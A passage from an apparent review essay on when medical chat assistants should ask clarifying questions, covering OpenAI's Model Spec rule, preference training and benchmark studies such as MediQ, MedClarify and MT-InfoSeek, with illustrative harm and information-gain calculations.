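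The exception for mistakes that could cause serious harm could cover much of medicine. A wrong guess about a headache is usually harmless but occasionally fatal, so on a careful reading of the rule, the assistant should ask how the headache started. OpenAI also ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, even if the wrong answer is hedged. But to apply the exception, the model has to recognise that a message with no alarming words could still come from someone in danger.

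In one example from this part of the document, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. OpenAI counts both a flat refusal and a guess of ibuprofen as violations. This is sound, but the case is easy because the blur makes the missing fact obvious, whereas nothing in the headache message shows that the sender takes a blood thinner.

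Another medical example is about dizziness. According to a page on the Spec's medical guidance on phosseini, a personal site, the model should offer general information about possible causes, such as dehydration or low blood pressure, and encourage the user to see a professional. That is safer than a confident diagnosis, but the description doesn't mention asking the user any questions.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the rule's original heading as "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". By the version covered in his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the heading had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The rule is a guideline, the lowest of OpenAI's levels of authority, so a user or app developer can override it without saying so. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for only code, and the assistant should choose a reasonable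 interpretation instead of asking which one the developer meant.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer guidance on false premises, a new section on capabilities and limits, and some smaller changes, but nothing specific about clarifying questions.

A model might not follow its developer's published rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a public framework for model behaviour and partly a target, which the company uses to train and evaluate its models. GPT-5.4 tended to answer too soon in Handler and colleagues' test. It could be falling short of the rule, or it could be following the default of trying first and misjudging when the exception applies.

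### Is single-turn training the cause?

The experiments make it likely that judging single replies contributes to the problem, but none tests this directly. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same candidate replies, with raters judging the first reply for one copy and the finished conversation for the other. It would then compare how often each copy asked questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgement only in models that always asked questions. Wu and colleagues measured how often their model asked questions, but compared it with the original model instead of one trained on immediate rewards. Shaikh and colleagues varied the amount of preference training, but did not try training that took later turns into account.

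The models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are also small or out of date, so they reflect training practices from 2023 and 2024. Handler and colleagues found that newer models still answer too soon, but the companies reveal too little about their current preference training for us to know whether the cause is the same.

The medical evidence on the cause is indirect. Sayres and colleagues got a Gemini model to ask questions through training and prompting, which shows that the behaviour can change but not what caused it. A recent version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic dialogue system, takes histories using a general model without medical fine-tuning. General training evidently leaves the ability intact, so the problem is more likely that models don't use it when they should.

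Several other explanations could account for part of the behaviour:

- **Length.** Preference training tends to make replies longer, as Shaikh and colleagues note. A clarifying question is short, so it may lose to a long answer even if the raters have nothing against questions.
- **Product instructions.** Companies can give a chat assistant hidden instructions that encourage direct answers. These may matter in some apps, but they are unlikely to be the main cause, because models also answered too soon with the prompts that Handler and colleagues wrote themselves.
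- **Users' dislike of delay.** Some people won't answer a question, and a developer may reasonably decide to give them something useful straight away.
- **Poor judgement.** A model may be willing to ask but fail to notice that an important fact is missing.

Delaying the answer matters in the headache example because some users may not reply to the question. If those users get no benefit, asking is worth 0.85 multiplied by the share of users who reply, so it beats a direct answer worth 0.6 only if more than about 71% do. In Paruchuri and colleagues' chat logs, only 45% of conversations continued past the user's first message. That figure doesn't measure how many users would reply to a question, because many of those who stopped already had their answer and no reason to write again. But a developer who saw large numbers of people leave after a question would have a reason to avoid asking, regardless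 of how raters judge replies.

People don't always mind questions, though. Wu and colleagues had 201 paid participants write documents with one of three assistants. Those who used the model trained to look ahead were 17.6% more satisfied than the comparison users and spent 10.4% less time than people using the original model. Some still complained that it asked for information they had already given. A version that was only prompted to ask more questions took longer to use, and one participant wrote that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study can't show how many people would have given up. Someone worried about a symptom may also be less patient than someone paid to write a blog post.

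Poor judgement is the hardest of these explanations to separate from single-turn training, because a model that gains nothing by asking has little chance to learn when to ask. Shaikh and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions when needed. Follow-ups in the emotional support conversations rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, well above the human rate of 27.9%, but they still often came at different points from those humans chose. The models trained on later outcomes had a milder version of this problem. Zhang and colleagues' Llama 2 model was barely better than chance at identifying ambiguous questions, and Wu and colleagues' model asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the clear ones. Changing the reward would probably make a model ask more, but developers would still have to teach it to recognise when a fact is missing.

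## Deciding whether to ask or to answer

An assistant that is willing to ask questions still has to notice when it has too few facts to answer, before it can choose a question or use the reply. Needless questions waste the user's time and may delay care, but failing to ask a necessary one can leave a dangerous cause undetected.

### What a question is worth

According to decision theory, an assistant should ask a question when the user's reply could change its advice and the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

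Suppose that 2% of the people who send the headache message from earlier have a dangerous cause, such as a bleed around the brain. The assistant can either refer someone for urgent assessment or tell them to treat the headache at home. Telling someone with a dangerous cause to treat the headache at home does 100 units of harm. Referring someone who didn't need it does 1 unit, from lost hours and worry. These numbers are illustrative.

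If the assistant doesn't ask a question, it has to give everyone the same advice. Sending everyone home causes an average harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2. Referring everyone causes an average harm of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so it is the better policy, even though 98 of every 100 referrals are needless.

Now suppose the assistant first asks whether the pain came on suddenly. Ninety percent of people with a dangerous cause say yes (the question's sensitivity), and 90% of people without one say no (its specificity). The assistant refers those who say yes and sends the others home. The table shows the results for 1,000 people.

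| Policy | Dangerous causes sent home | Needless referrals | Average harm per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone home | 20 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | 980 | 0.98 |
| Ask, then refer those who say yes | 2 | 98 | 0.298 |

Asking the question cuts the average harm from 0.98 to 0.298 units per person, a difference of 0.682. It is therefore worth asking if its downsides, including the user's time and any harm from the delay, add up to less than that.

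The question helps because its answers lead to different advice. With these harms, referral is better whenever the chance of a dangerous cause is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. A yes raises the chance from 2% to 15.5%, and a no lowers it to 0.23%. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, a no would lower it only to 1.3%, which is still above the threshold. The assistant would then refer everyone, and asking would not help.

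The decision also depends heavily on how bad a missed case is. If a missed case did 1,000 units of harm, the threshold for referral would fall to about 0.1%, and even the 90% question couldn't justify sending anyone home. The assistant would need to ask at least one more good question, and a clinician would normally ask several.

### How MediQ tests the decision

A language model doesn't get these probabilities with the message, so it has to judge whether it has enough information to answer. *MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024, a different team from ChatDoctor's) introduced the first widely used test of that judgement in medicine. It turns exam cases into short consultations in which one program, the patient module, holds the record and another, the expert module, has to answer a multiple-choice question about the patient.

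The cases come from 1,272 MedQA exam questions and 140 skin cases in a set called CRAFT-MD. The expert starts with only the patient's age, sex and chief complaint. In an example from Li and colleagues' slides, the expert has to pick the most likely cause of anaemia in a 27-year-old woman who is nine weeks pregnant. The options are vitamin B12 deficiency, anaemia of pregnancy, iron deficiency and thalassaemia trait, which is an inherited condition affecting haemoglobin. The opening facts aren't enough to choose between them. According to the rest of the record, she is vegetarian, moved from Nepal seven years ago and has a high number of unusually small red blood cells. The blood results point to thalassaemia trait.

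MediQ lets the expert ask for test results and examination findings as well as symptoms, so it covers more than history taking. Someone typing at home may not have those results or findings.

The patient module is a language model that plays a patient from a case record and reveals facts when asked. It breaks the record into single facts. For each question, it selects at most two facts that answer the question, or replies that the patient can't answer and the expert shouldn't ask again. Li and colleagues chose this design because GPT-3.5 was unreliable when it read the whole record and replied directly. In one case, it wrote that a patient who took no medicines had started insulin the week before. Selecting from a list of facts raised the share of statements supported by the record from 55.9% to 89.1%.

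The expert module works in five steps:

1. **Initial assessment.** The model writes a paragraph about the symptoms, the answer options and what might be missing.
2. **Abstention.** It judges whether it is confident enough to answer. If it isn't, it abstains, which means that it withholds an answer because it has too little information.
3. **Question generation.** After abstaining, it writes one short question about the missing fact it considers most important.
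4. **Information integration.** The program adds the question and the patient's reply to the log, and the model returns to the abstention step.
5. **Decision.** Once the model is confident enough, it picks an option.

### What happened when models could ask

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3. They first had each model answer without any conversation, using the full record, only the opening facts, or no patient facts. They then let the models ask questions. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

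| What GPT-3.5 had to work with | Exam cases | Skin cases |
|---|---|---|
| No patient facts | 36.7% | 29.3% |
| Opening facts | 45.6% | 53.6% |
| Opening facts and the option to ask | 42.2% | 45.0% |
| Opening facts and the best confidence method | 50.2% | 59.3% |
| Full record | 55.8% | 82.1% |

The models never asked a question unless the prompt gave them the option. Sayres and colleagues, who studied real users, found a question in about one in ten first replies. The exam format probably explains much of the difference, because an instruction to answer with one of four letters discourages any other reply.

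When given the option to ask, the model could respond with either an answer letter or a single question, but in most cases it still asked nothing. On average, the models' accuracy was 11.3% lower in relative terms than when they answered from the same opening facts with no chance to ask. For GPT-3.5 on the exam cases, the drop was 3.4 percentage points.

GPT-4 was an important exception to the average, as it did better with the option in both collections. Larger models also tended to ask more questions than smaller ones from the same family. All four models are now old, so the 11.3% isn't a reliable estimate for current assistants.

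### Why the bare option hurt

Li and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's conversations about the exam cases to find out why a chance to learn more would make a model less accurate.

Some of GPT-3.5's questions had no answer in the record. It often asked these again, despite instructions not to repeat itself, and every failed exchange stayed in the log it read before answering. Deleting either the unanswerable questions or the repeated ones raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Deleting both kinds helped no more, perhaps because they were largely the same questions.

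The dialogue format also lowered scores somewhat. Li and colleagues rewrote the conversations as paragraphs, which are closer to the documents that make up most of a model's early training data. When they also removed the repeats, GPT-3.5 scored 5.7 points higher than with the raw conversation and 2.3 points higher than with the opening facts alone. So GPT-3.5 had collected useful facts by asking questions, but it couldn't make good use of them in a long, repetitive exchange.

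Part of the problem is the test. MediQ's patient module answers from an exam record, which contains only what the question writer put in. If the expert asks about recent travel and the record doesn't mention any, the module can't answer, though most real patients could. A model that asks sensible questions may therefore look worse in MediQ than it would with a person.

### Asking the model how confident it is

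When the model was only given the option to ask a question, it decided whether to ask as part of its reply. Li and colleagues next made that decision a separate step. The model first rated its confidence, then answered if the rating was above a set threshold and asked a question otherwise.

They tried three kinds of confidence rating: a probability between 0 and 1, a plain yes or no, and a five-point scale that defined each level. On their own, these performed about equally well. Accuracy improved when the model also had to write a one-sentence reason for its rating. Repeated sampling, where the model rates the same situation several times and the program combines the results, lowered accuracy by itself but raised it when the model also wrote reasons.

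The best version combined the five-point scale, written reasons and three samples. Li and colleagues report that it was 22.3% more accurate, in relative terms, than the bare option and 12.1% more accurate than answering from the opening facts. It closed 51.2% of the accuracy gap between answering from the opening facts and answering from the full record.

These headline figures appear to describe GPT-3.5 on the exam cases. The accuracies in the table give slightly lower figures, a 19% improvement with 45% of the gap closed. On the skin cases, where the missing facts mattered much more, the method closed only about a fifth of the gap. Even with the method, smaller models had difficulty doing better than when they answered from the opening facts alone.

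The improvement also varied between specialties. GPT-3.5's accuracy on eye cases rose from 18.2% to 45.5% with questions, while in family medicine and psychiatry the conversation sometimes confused the model.

The written reasons also led to better questions, so better timing doesn't explain all of the improvement. In one case, the model noted that a patient had listed their medicines without mentioning liver disease, and then asked about yellow skin and dark urine. Li and colleagues tested this by hiding the reasons from the step that writes the question. With the reasons hidden, models that wrote them did no better, for a given number of questions, than models that didn't. The reasons did make the confidence ratings more cautious and somewhat more accurate.

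Accuracy generally rose with the number of questions, but only up to a point. After that, the questions became increasingly irrelevant or repetitive. Asking every patient the same number of questions eventually lowered accuracy.

A confidence threshold also leaves out the harm of being wrong. Li and colleagues' slides list thresholds between 60% and 90%. A model that correctly estimated a 98% chance that a headache was harmless would clear all of them and stop asking. But in the calculation above, the assistant shouldn't send anyone home until that chance is over 99%. MediQ's accuracy score can't reveal this problem, because it counts a missed bleed the same as a wrong guess about a rash.

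### Right answers without questions

A more basic objection is that a model can do well in MediQ without asking anything. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave the opening facts to Qwen3-30B, an open model, and told it to choose an option without asking questions. It got 69% of the skin cases right, and 60% and 58% in two sets of exam cases. With the full record, it scored 91%, 88% and 86%.

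Even perfect questioning could add only 22 to 28 percentage points to this model's accuracy. The rest of the score comes from medical knowledge and good guesses, so final accuracy overstates how well a model seeks information. A newer model could beat an older one in MediQ just by guessing better from the opening facts.

The exam format makes guessing easier. The four answer options narrow the possibilities before the conversation starts, and many of the questions aren't about a diagnosis. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used a text filter and found that only 129 of the 1,272 exam cases directly asked for a diagnosis. A question about the best treatment may have a usual answer that the model can choose without knowing much about the patient.

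Guessing the usual answer has limits, though. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which option was the most common in general, and that option was correct in only 33.7% of cases. GPT-3.5 chose that option half the time when it had no facts about the patient and about 40% of the time when it had the opening facts. An assistant that assumes every headache is a tension headache is guessing in the same way. It is more likely to be right, but its mistakes have much worse consequences.

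Asking seems to help more when the opening contains less information. *MedClarify* (2026) took 129 diagnostic cases from MediQ and hid their clinical features. A model got 26.0% right without asking questions, 41.2% after a simple form of questioning, and 50.4% when given the complete cases. This gain contrasts with the 11.3% fall, but the two studies also used different questioning methods, so the amount of information in the opening may not fully explain the difference.

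Huang and colleagues propose a measure called final sufficiency, which records whether the facts a model has collected leave only one possible answer, regardless of the answer the model gives. An assistant that correctly guesses a tension headache without ever asking how the headache started is scored as accurate but fails on sufficiency.

They also test each opening with every outcome consistent with it, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the most likely one. On these problems, models often stopped asking questions too early, partly because they underestimated how much information was missing.

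The measure works only for problems with explicit rules about which facts settle the answer. Huang and colleagues could write such rules for logic puzzles and gene networks, but a patient's complaint rarely comes with any. Their tests also treat all questions as equally burdensome, which they acknowledge isn't true in practice. Asking about a fever takes seconds, whereas a scan takes much longer and may carry some risk. A chat assistant would also need something like the harm calculation, because some missing facts would never change the advice.

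### Answering, asking or handing over

Many tests of abstention let a model either answer or decline. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object that this treats two situations as one, because a model may decline either when one more fact could settle the matter or when the patient needs a clinician whatever the next answer is. They cite two other studies from 2026. One found that models with high diagnostic accuracy don't necessarily abstain appropriately, and the other found that models often commit to an answer even when the instructions explicitly allow them to abstain.

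In Yang and Wu's test, the model can give a diagnosis from a supplied list, ask for one more fact, or defer the case to a clinician. They took 50 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients, and presented each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its recorded facts, making 200 situations.

The design prevents the model from using the test format as a clue. When the model chooses its action, it has only the facts revealed so far, with no indication of whether any others are hidden, or how many. If it chooses to ask, it gets a list of the remaining questions without their answers and picks one. The program looks up the answer in the record, and the model then has to decide or defer.

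| Choice | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 18.5% | 65% | 53.5% |
| Ask | 65% | 33.5% | 21% |
| Defer | 16.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| Ask when no facts were left to reveal | 50% | 6% | 2% |

The last row covers only the 50 situations in which the model already had the whole record. At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. In the most common disagreement, Qwen asked a question while Gemini and GPT gave a diagnosis. Whether a patient gets a question or a diagnosis may therefore depend heavily on which model they use.

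We can't tell from these results which model has the best policy, because DDXPlus records the correct diagnosis for each case but not whether the model should have decided, asked or deferred. Even Qwen's questions about complete records may have been reasonable, since a clinician might also want a fact missing from the synthetic record. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Yang and Wu turned off the extra reasoning GPT does before answering but left Qwen and Gemini on their default settings.

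They also tested whether Qwen's questions were useful. In 105 situations where Qwen asked a question and a hidden fact was available, they compared giving it the fact it chose with giving it one drawn at random from the same record. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 67.6% of situations after the chosen fact and 57.1% after the random one. It gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of all the situations after the chosen fact and 38.1% after the random one. Both differences could be due to chance. Among the diagnoses it gave, a slightly smaller share were correct after the chosen fact (64.8% compared with 66.7%). Receiving the fact it chose may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable.

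Yang and Wu then gave Qwen the same situations with only two actions, decide or abstain. It made a correct diagnosis in 52.5% of them and a wrong one in 16%. With three actions, the rates had been 39% and 15%. The third action therefore reduced correct diagnoses much more than wrong ones.

Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much more harm a wrong diagnosis does than a needless handover. If it were 100 times as bad, it would be worth giving up 13 or 14 correct diagnoses to prevent one wrong one. But the fall in wrong diagnoses was small enough to be due to chance, and the true effect could be an increase.

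Wrong diagnoses fell from 18% to 4% when Qwen had the whole record. But in half of those cases, it asked for another fact when there was none left to reveal, so the test recorded no diagnosis. An assistant that did this with a real patient would avoid mistakes by never giving advice.

### When advice should come first

The harm calculation also shows when an assistant shouldn't wait for an answer. With the original harms, the 90% question can change the advice only if the chance of a dangerous cause is between about 0.1% and 8%. Above that range, the person needs urgent care even if they answer no, so waiting for the reply delays help.

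The father in the earlier example, who has a drooping face and a weak arm, is far above the 8% threshold, so the assistant should first tell the user to call an ambulance. Once help is on the way, it can ask when the symptoms began, because stroke treatment depends on how long ago they started.

This exception has to stay fairly narrow. In the example, a message that mentions only a bad headache is at 2%, inside the range where a question is useful. Treating every such message as an emergency would mean referring everyone again, with 980 needless referrals per 1,000 people. Yang and Wu warn that ineffective questions can prolong a consultation without improving the decision, and that inappropriate deferrals can delay care or add to clinicians' workload. They call for explicit escalation criteria to be set before anyone deploys such a system.

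For messages inside the range, the assistant can often ask and advise in the same reply, which protects people who never answer. Suppose the assistant sends only the question, and everyone who doesn't reply stays at home, with an average harm of 2. Asking is then better than referring everyone only if more than about 60% of people reply, even if the question itself has no downside. If the message also tells people to get assessed that day if they can't answer, and they follow that advice, those who don't reply are no worse off than if the assistant had referred everyone, so asking is better however few people reply.

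A list of warning signs can serve a similar purpose with fewer needless referrals, as long as users apply it correctly to themselves. For the headache, the assistant could ask how the pain started and list the warning signs that mean the user should go to an emergency department. In the same message, it could suggest paracetamol unless the user has liver disease. It should not suggest ibuprofen until the user has answered the questions about pregnancy and blood thinners.

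## Choosing questions and using the replies

An assistant could ask dozens of questions about a headache, but most users will answer only a few, so it needs a way to tell which will help most. It then has to take the replies into account in its advice, but models sometimes collect the right fact and still give the wrong answer.

### Measuring what a question reveals

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is. If the possible diagnoses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

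H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when one diagnosis is certain and 1 when two are equally likely, and it tends to rise as the probability spreads over more diagnoses.

Suppose an assistant assigns a patient's headache a probability of 0.5 of being a tension headache, 0.3 of being a migraine and 0.2 of being caused by a sinus infection. The entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits. A question's information gain is how much it should reduce the entropy on average, with each possible reply weighted by its probability.

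The assistant could ask whether the pain feels like a tight band around the head. Suppose 90% of people with a tension headache would answer yes, and 10% of people with either of the other conditions. Or it could ask about recent stress, and 50%, 50% and 40% of people with the three conditions would answer yes. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| | Tension headache | Migraine | Sinus infection | Entropy (bits) |
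|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.485 |
| Tight band: yes | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.566 |
| Tight band: no | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.343 |
| Recent stress: yes | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 1.445 |
| Recent stress: no | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.514 |

The band question yields about 0.53 bits of information and the stress question about 0.005. Roughly half of all users would say yes to each question. But a yes about the band comes mostly from people with tension headaches, whereas people report stress about equally often whatever is causing the pain.

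### Why the most informative question may not be the safest

Information gain doesn't account for how serious each diagnosis is. Suppose the assistant also allows a 2% chance of a bleed around the brain, as in the earlier harm calculation, and reduces the other three probabilities to make room. Suppose half of the people with a bleed would describe a tight band. The band question still gains 0.52 bits, but the chance of a bleed stays at 2% whether the user answers yes or no. The reply helps to distinguish a tension headache from a migraine, but it can't affect whether the user should go to hospital.

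Asking whether the pain came on suddenly gains only 0.049 bits, less than a tenth as much. A bleed is so unlikely that ruling it out removes little uncertainty. Yet with the accuracy assumed earlier, this question cut the average harm by more than two-thirds, while the band question wouldn't have cut it at all. An assistant that ranked questions by information gain alone would ask about the band first, and might recommend paracetamol before asking about the onset.

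One way to avoid this is to score each question by the harm it should prevent, but someone would have to quantify the harms. A cruder option is to ask about red flags first and use information gain only to choose among the remaining questions. Clinicians could write and check the list of red flags in advance.

### A system that scores its questions

*MedClarify*, the source of the earlier results on cases with hidden findings, describes a system that chooses questions largely by information gain. The system uses an ordinary language model without retraining it.

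At each turn, the model lists five candidate diagnoses and gives each a confidence score between 0.1 and 1. It then writes five questions. It uses four of them to try to refute the leading diagnosis, comparing it with a different candidate each time. It uses the fifth to check for conditions that aren't on the list.

To score a question, the system has the model write a new list of diagnoses for a yes and another for a no. Information gain makes up 50% of the score. A further 35% rewards questions whose two replies lead to unrelated branches of the International Classification of Diseases, so that one reply can rule out a whole family of conditions. The last 15% rewards keeping a broad range of diagnoses under consideration.

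The system asks the question with the highest score, then uses the reply to update the probability of each diagnosis with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each diagnosis's previous probability by how likely the reply would be if that diagnosis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The researchers added this step because a model that scores its diagnoses afresh each turn tends to give too much weight to the same few striking details and lose information from earlier replies. The questions stop after ten turns, or sooner if the leading diagnosis's probability passes 0.97 or is more than 0.85 above the next highest.

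The formula for information gain can undervalue questions about red flags because it gives the imagined yes and the imagined no equal weight, however likely each is. In the headache example, only 11.6% of people would say that the pain came on suddenly. With equal weights, that question's gain is −0.09 bits, because a yes makes a bleed a serious possibility and so leaves the diagnosis less certain than before. The other parts of the score might offset this, since the two replies point to different kinds of disease. But the score doesn't account for how dangerous a condition is, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the safety of the questions.

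### What better questions added

The researchers tested the system on 469 diagnostic cases from three collections: MediQ, MedQA and picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They hid everything except the patient's demographic details and main symptom, and a simulated patient answered the questions. They compared the system with a simpler version that asked questions without scoring them. The table shows how often the leading diagnosis was wrong with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model. The averages weight the three collections equally.

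| | NEJM | MediQ | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main symptom, no questions | 91.3% | 74.0% | 84.8% | 83.4% |
| Unscored questions | 72.0% | 58.8% | 55.7% | 62.2% |
| Scored questions | 63.9% | 53.9% | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| Complete case, no questions | 63.2% | 49.6% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

Asking questions of any kind accounts for about 21 of the 27 percentage points of improvement. Scoring the questions and Bayesian updating together added about 6. *MedClarify* claims in its introduction that errors fell by about 48%, but these figures give 32%, the number in its discussion.

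The extra benefit may shrink as models improve. On the MediQ cases, scored questions raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy by 7.8 points but GPT-5.1's by only 2.3, or about three patients out of 129. Still, the scoring made the system's confidence more trustworthy. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16 points, compared with 37 for the simpler version.

An assistant talking to someone at home would probably gain less from asking questions than the table suggests. As in MediQ, the simulated patient could supply test results that someone at home may not have. When the researchers hid one kind of information at a time, accuracy fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results and 16.6 without imaging, but by only 7.2 without the symptoms. The system also asked roughly nine questions per case, which is a lot for someone who expected an answer to the first message.

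One of the study's examples is a 50-year-old man who has had severe pain in the lower chest for an hour. After ten scored questions, the system correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis. The simpler version settled on acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, which counted as an error in the test. But its second question was about a difference in pulse or blood pressure between the arms, a possible sign of a torn aorta, while the scored version didn't ask about the pulses until its ninth. Either diagnosis would send the man to hospital, and a chat assistant should have told him to call an ambulance before asking any of these questions.

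### Two other ways to choose

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) searches medical textbooks for passages about each possible answer, instead of relying on what the model learned in training, and builds a network linking diseases to symptoms and other findings. Where the passages are vague, it can assign belief to a group such as "flu or COVID" without dividing it between the two. It measures uncertainty with a variant of entropy called Deng entropy, which distinguishes not knowing from an even split. The uncertainty is 1.585 bits if all the belief rests on the undivided pair, and 1 bit if the evidence supports each disease equally.

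The system first asks questions that break up these groups, then questions that separate single diseases. It weights each possible reply by its likelihood, which avoids the half-and-half shortcut. If it isn't confident enough by the last turn, it abstains. *INFOGATHERER* reports better results than competing methods, with fewer questions asked, on medical and legal exam questions. But some of these are poor tests of history taking. One asks for the normal pressures in the right ventricle of the heart, and nothing the patient says would change the answer.

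The system in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) chooses questions without calculating information gain. One component interviews the user and proposes a cause, while another works through a list of possible causes. If they disagree, the system looks for something the user would have noticed under one explanation but not the other. The system diagnoses faulty equipment described in 303 technical forum threads, so it provides no medical evidence, but the method could carry over to medicine.

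In one example, a water pump sometimes fails to start because of either a faulty pressure switch or a worn starting capacitor. The system asks whether the motor hums or stays silent. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, which makes a faulty switch less likely. Even when the system's components agree on a cause, it looks for a rival cause that no question has tested yet. This would be useful in medicine, where everyone may agree on a tension headache before anyone has asked about its onset.

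Marozzo and Liò also limit the questions to what the user may already know from ordinary use, and don't ask for new tests. Questions for someone typing about a symptom at home need the same limit.

### When several facts are missing

The right advice often depends on more than one missing fact. Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems released in August 2026, to measure what happens as the number of missing facts grows. They call this number k and define it as the smallest number of facts that will settle the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be.

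Suppose ibuprofen suits someone only if they are not pregnant and don't take a blood thinner, so k is 2. A yes to either question rules out ibuprofen, but after a no to the first, the assistant still has to ask the second.

In the logic puzzles, models almost always noticed that something was missing, claiming to have everything they needed in only 0.6% of cases. They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of puzzles with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

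They also had trouble naming the missing facts. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing facts, or 20% with three. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only modestly. Huang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before their first question. Mentioning the specific facts it needed predicted whether a model would collect enough information, but a general remark about needing more did not. An assistant that writes "I'd need to know more about your headache" may therefore be no more likely to ask about its onset.

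The models then had to ask for one fact per turn and decide when to answer. With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash asked only 2.8 questions on average. It collected enough facts to settle the answer, a measure called final sufficiency, in 40.5% of puzzles. GPT-5 did so in 95.5%, partly because it tended to ask too many questions. In 81.5% of these puzzles, it kept asking after it had enough facts.

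A wasted first question did little harm if the second was useful. In these conversations, 12 of 14 models gathered enough information nearly as often as in those that started well (within 5 percentage points). Models also often gathered more of the information they needed when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns instead of asking them all at once, perhaps because each reply can guide the next question. But each extra turn may drive some users away.

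### Clinical decision trees

The medical part of the set, ClinGuide-MT, uses 59 decision trees from clinical textbooks and guidelines. In a simplified tree for pelvic pain, one branch starts with how long the pain has lasted, continues through a pregnancy test and a laparoscopy (an examination inside the abdomen with a camera), and ends in a recommendation. Huang and colleagues hid the last one to four findings on a branch. They let the model ask for these findings, but they also showed it irrelevant findings from other trees and never showed it the tree itself.

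The table compares the hardest logic puzzles with the hardest clinical tasks, using the version with ten irrelevant findings.

| | Logic: collected enough facts | Logic: right answer | Clinical: share of needed facts collected | Clinical: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 83.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 61.8% | 53.6% | 33.9% |

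Gemini 3 Flash did far worse than GPT-5 on the puzzles but better on the clinical tasks. The clinical tasks probably depend more on knowing which findings usually matter in pelvic pain than on working through formal rules. The evidence that models underestimate how much information is missing comes from the puzzles, so it may not describe their medical behaviour well. The clinical results show more directly that even the stronger models fail to collect some of the facts they need.

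The order of the questions also matters in the clinical tasks, because an early finding determines which later questions are relevant. For example, a clinician investigates acute pelvic pain differently from chronic pelvic pain. Models gave the right recommendation more often when they followed the order in the tree, even among conversations in which they obtained every necessary fact. In a statistical analysis of the clinical conversations, the share of necessary facts collected was the best predictor of a right answer, and correct order was generally the next best.

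It's less clear that the wrong order causes the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the models had chosen their own order. A model that requests a laparoscopy before a pregnancy test may be worse at interpreting the case, and it might have given the wrong answer with the same facts in any order. Shuffling the replies before giving them to the model would test this. A sensible order is still useful in an assistant because it can spare the user questions that an earlier reply has made irrelevant.

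### Having the fact and missing the answer

Models can obtain a missing fact and still give the wrong recommendation. This is clearest in the easiest clinical tasks, where only one finding is missing. Gemini 3 Flash obtained the finding in 98.7% of these tasks but gave the right recommendation in only 85.6%, so in at least 13% of them it had the finding but answered wrongly. GPT-5 obtained the finding in 88.1% and gave the right recommendation in 74.5%, so it also did this in at least 13% of the tasks.

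The test itself may have caused some of those errors. A language model matched each question to a finding, and a manual check of 200 of these matches found that 7% were clearly wrong. The models being tested also had to give the same recommendation as one textbook without seeing its tree, and another doctor might reasonably have recommended something else. Giving the models the trees word for word raised their accuracy substantially, but they still made mistakes.

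A better-controlled test used the game Twenty Questions, in which a model identifies a hidden animal, place, food or object by asking yes-or-no questions. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogues and asked each to name the target. Stronger models succeeded more often. Since every model read the same questions and replies, the difference must come from what each model knew and how well it combined the replies.

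In the game, the models' early questions ruled out most of the possibilities, but their later ones often failed to separate the few similar candidates that remained. When taking a headache history, an assistant might likewise quickly establish that the cause is probably harmless and then struggle to tell a migraine from a tension headache.

Models can also do worse simply because facts arrive in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing them over several turns. According to Huang and colleagues, models performed worse this way than when they received everything at once. The tasks covered code, databases, mathematics and writing. The models didn't have to ask for the missing pieces, so a poor choice of questions can't explain the drop.

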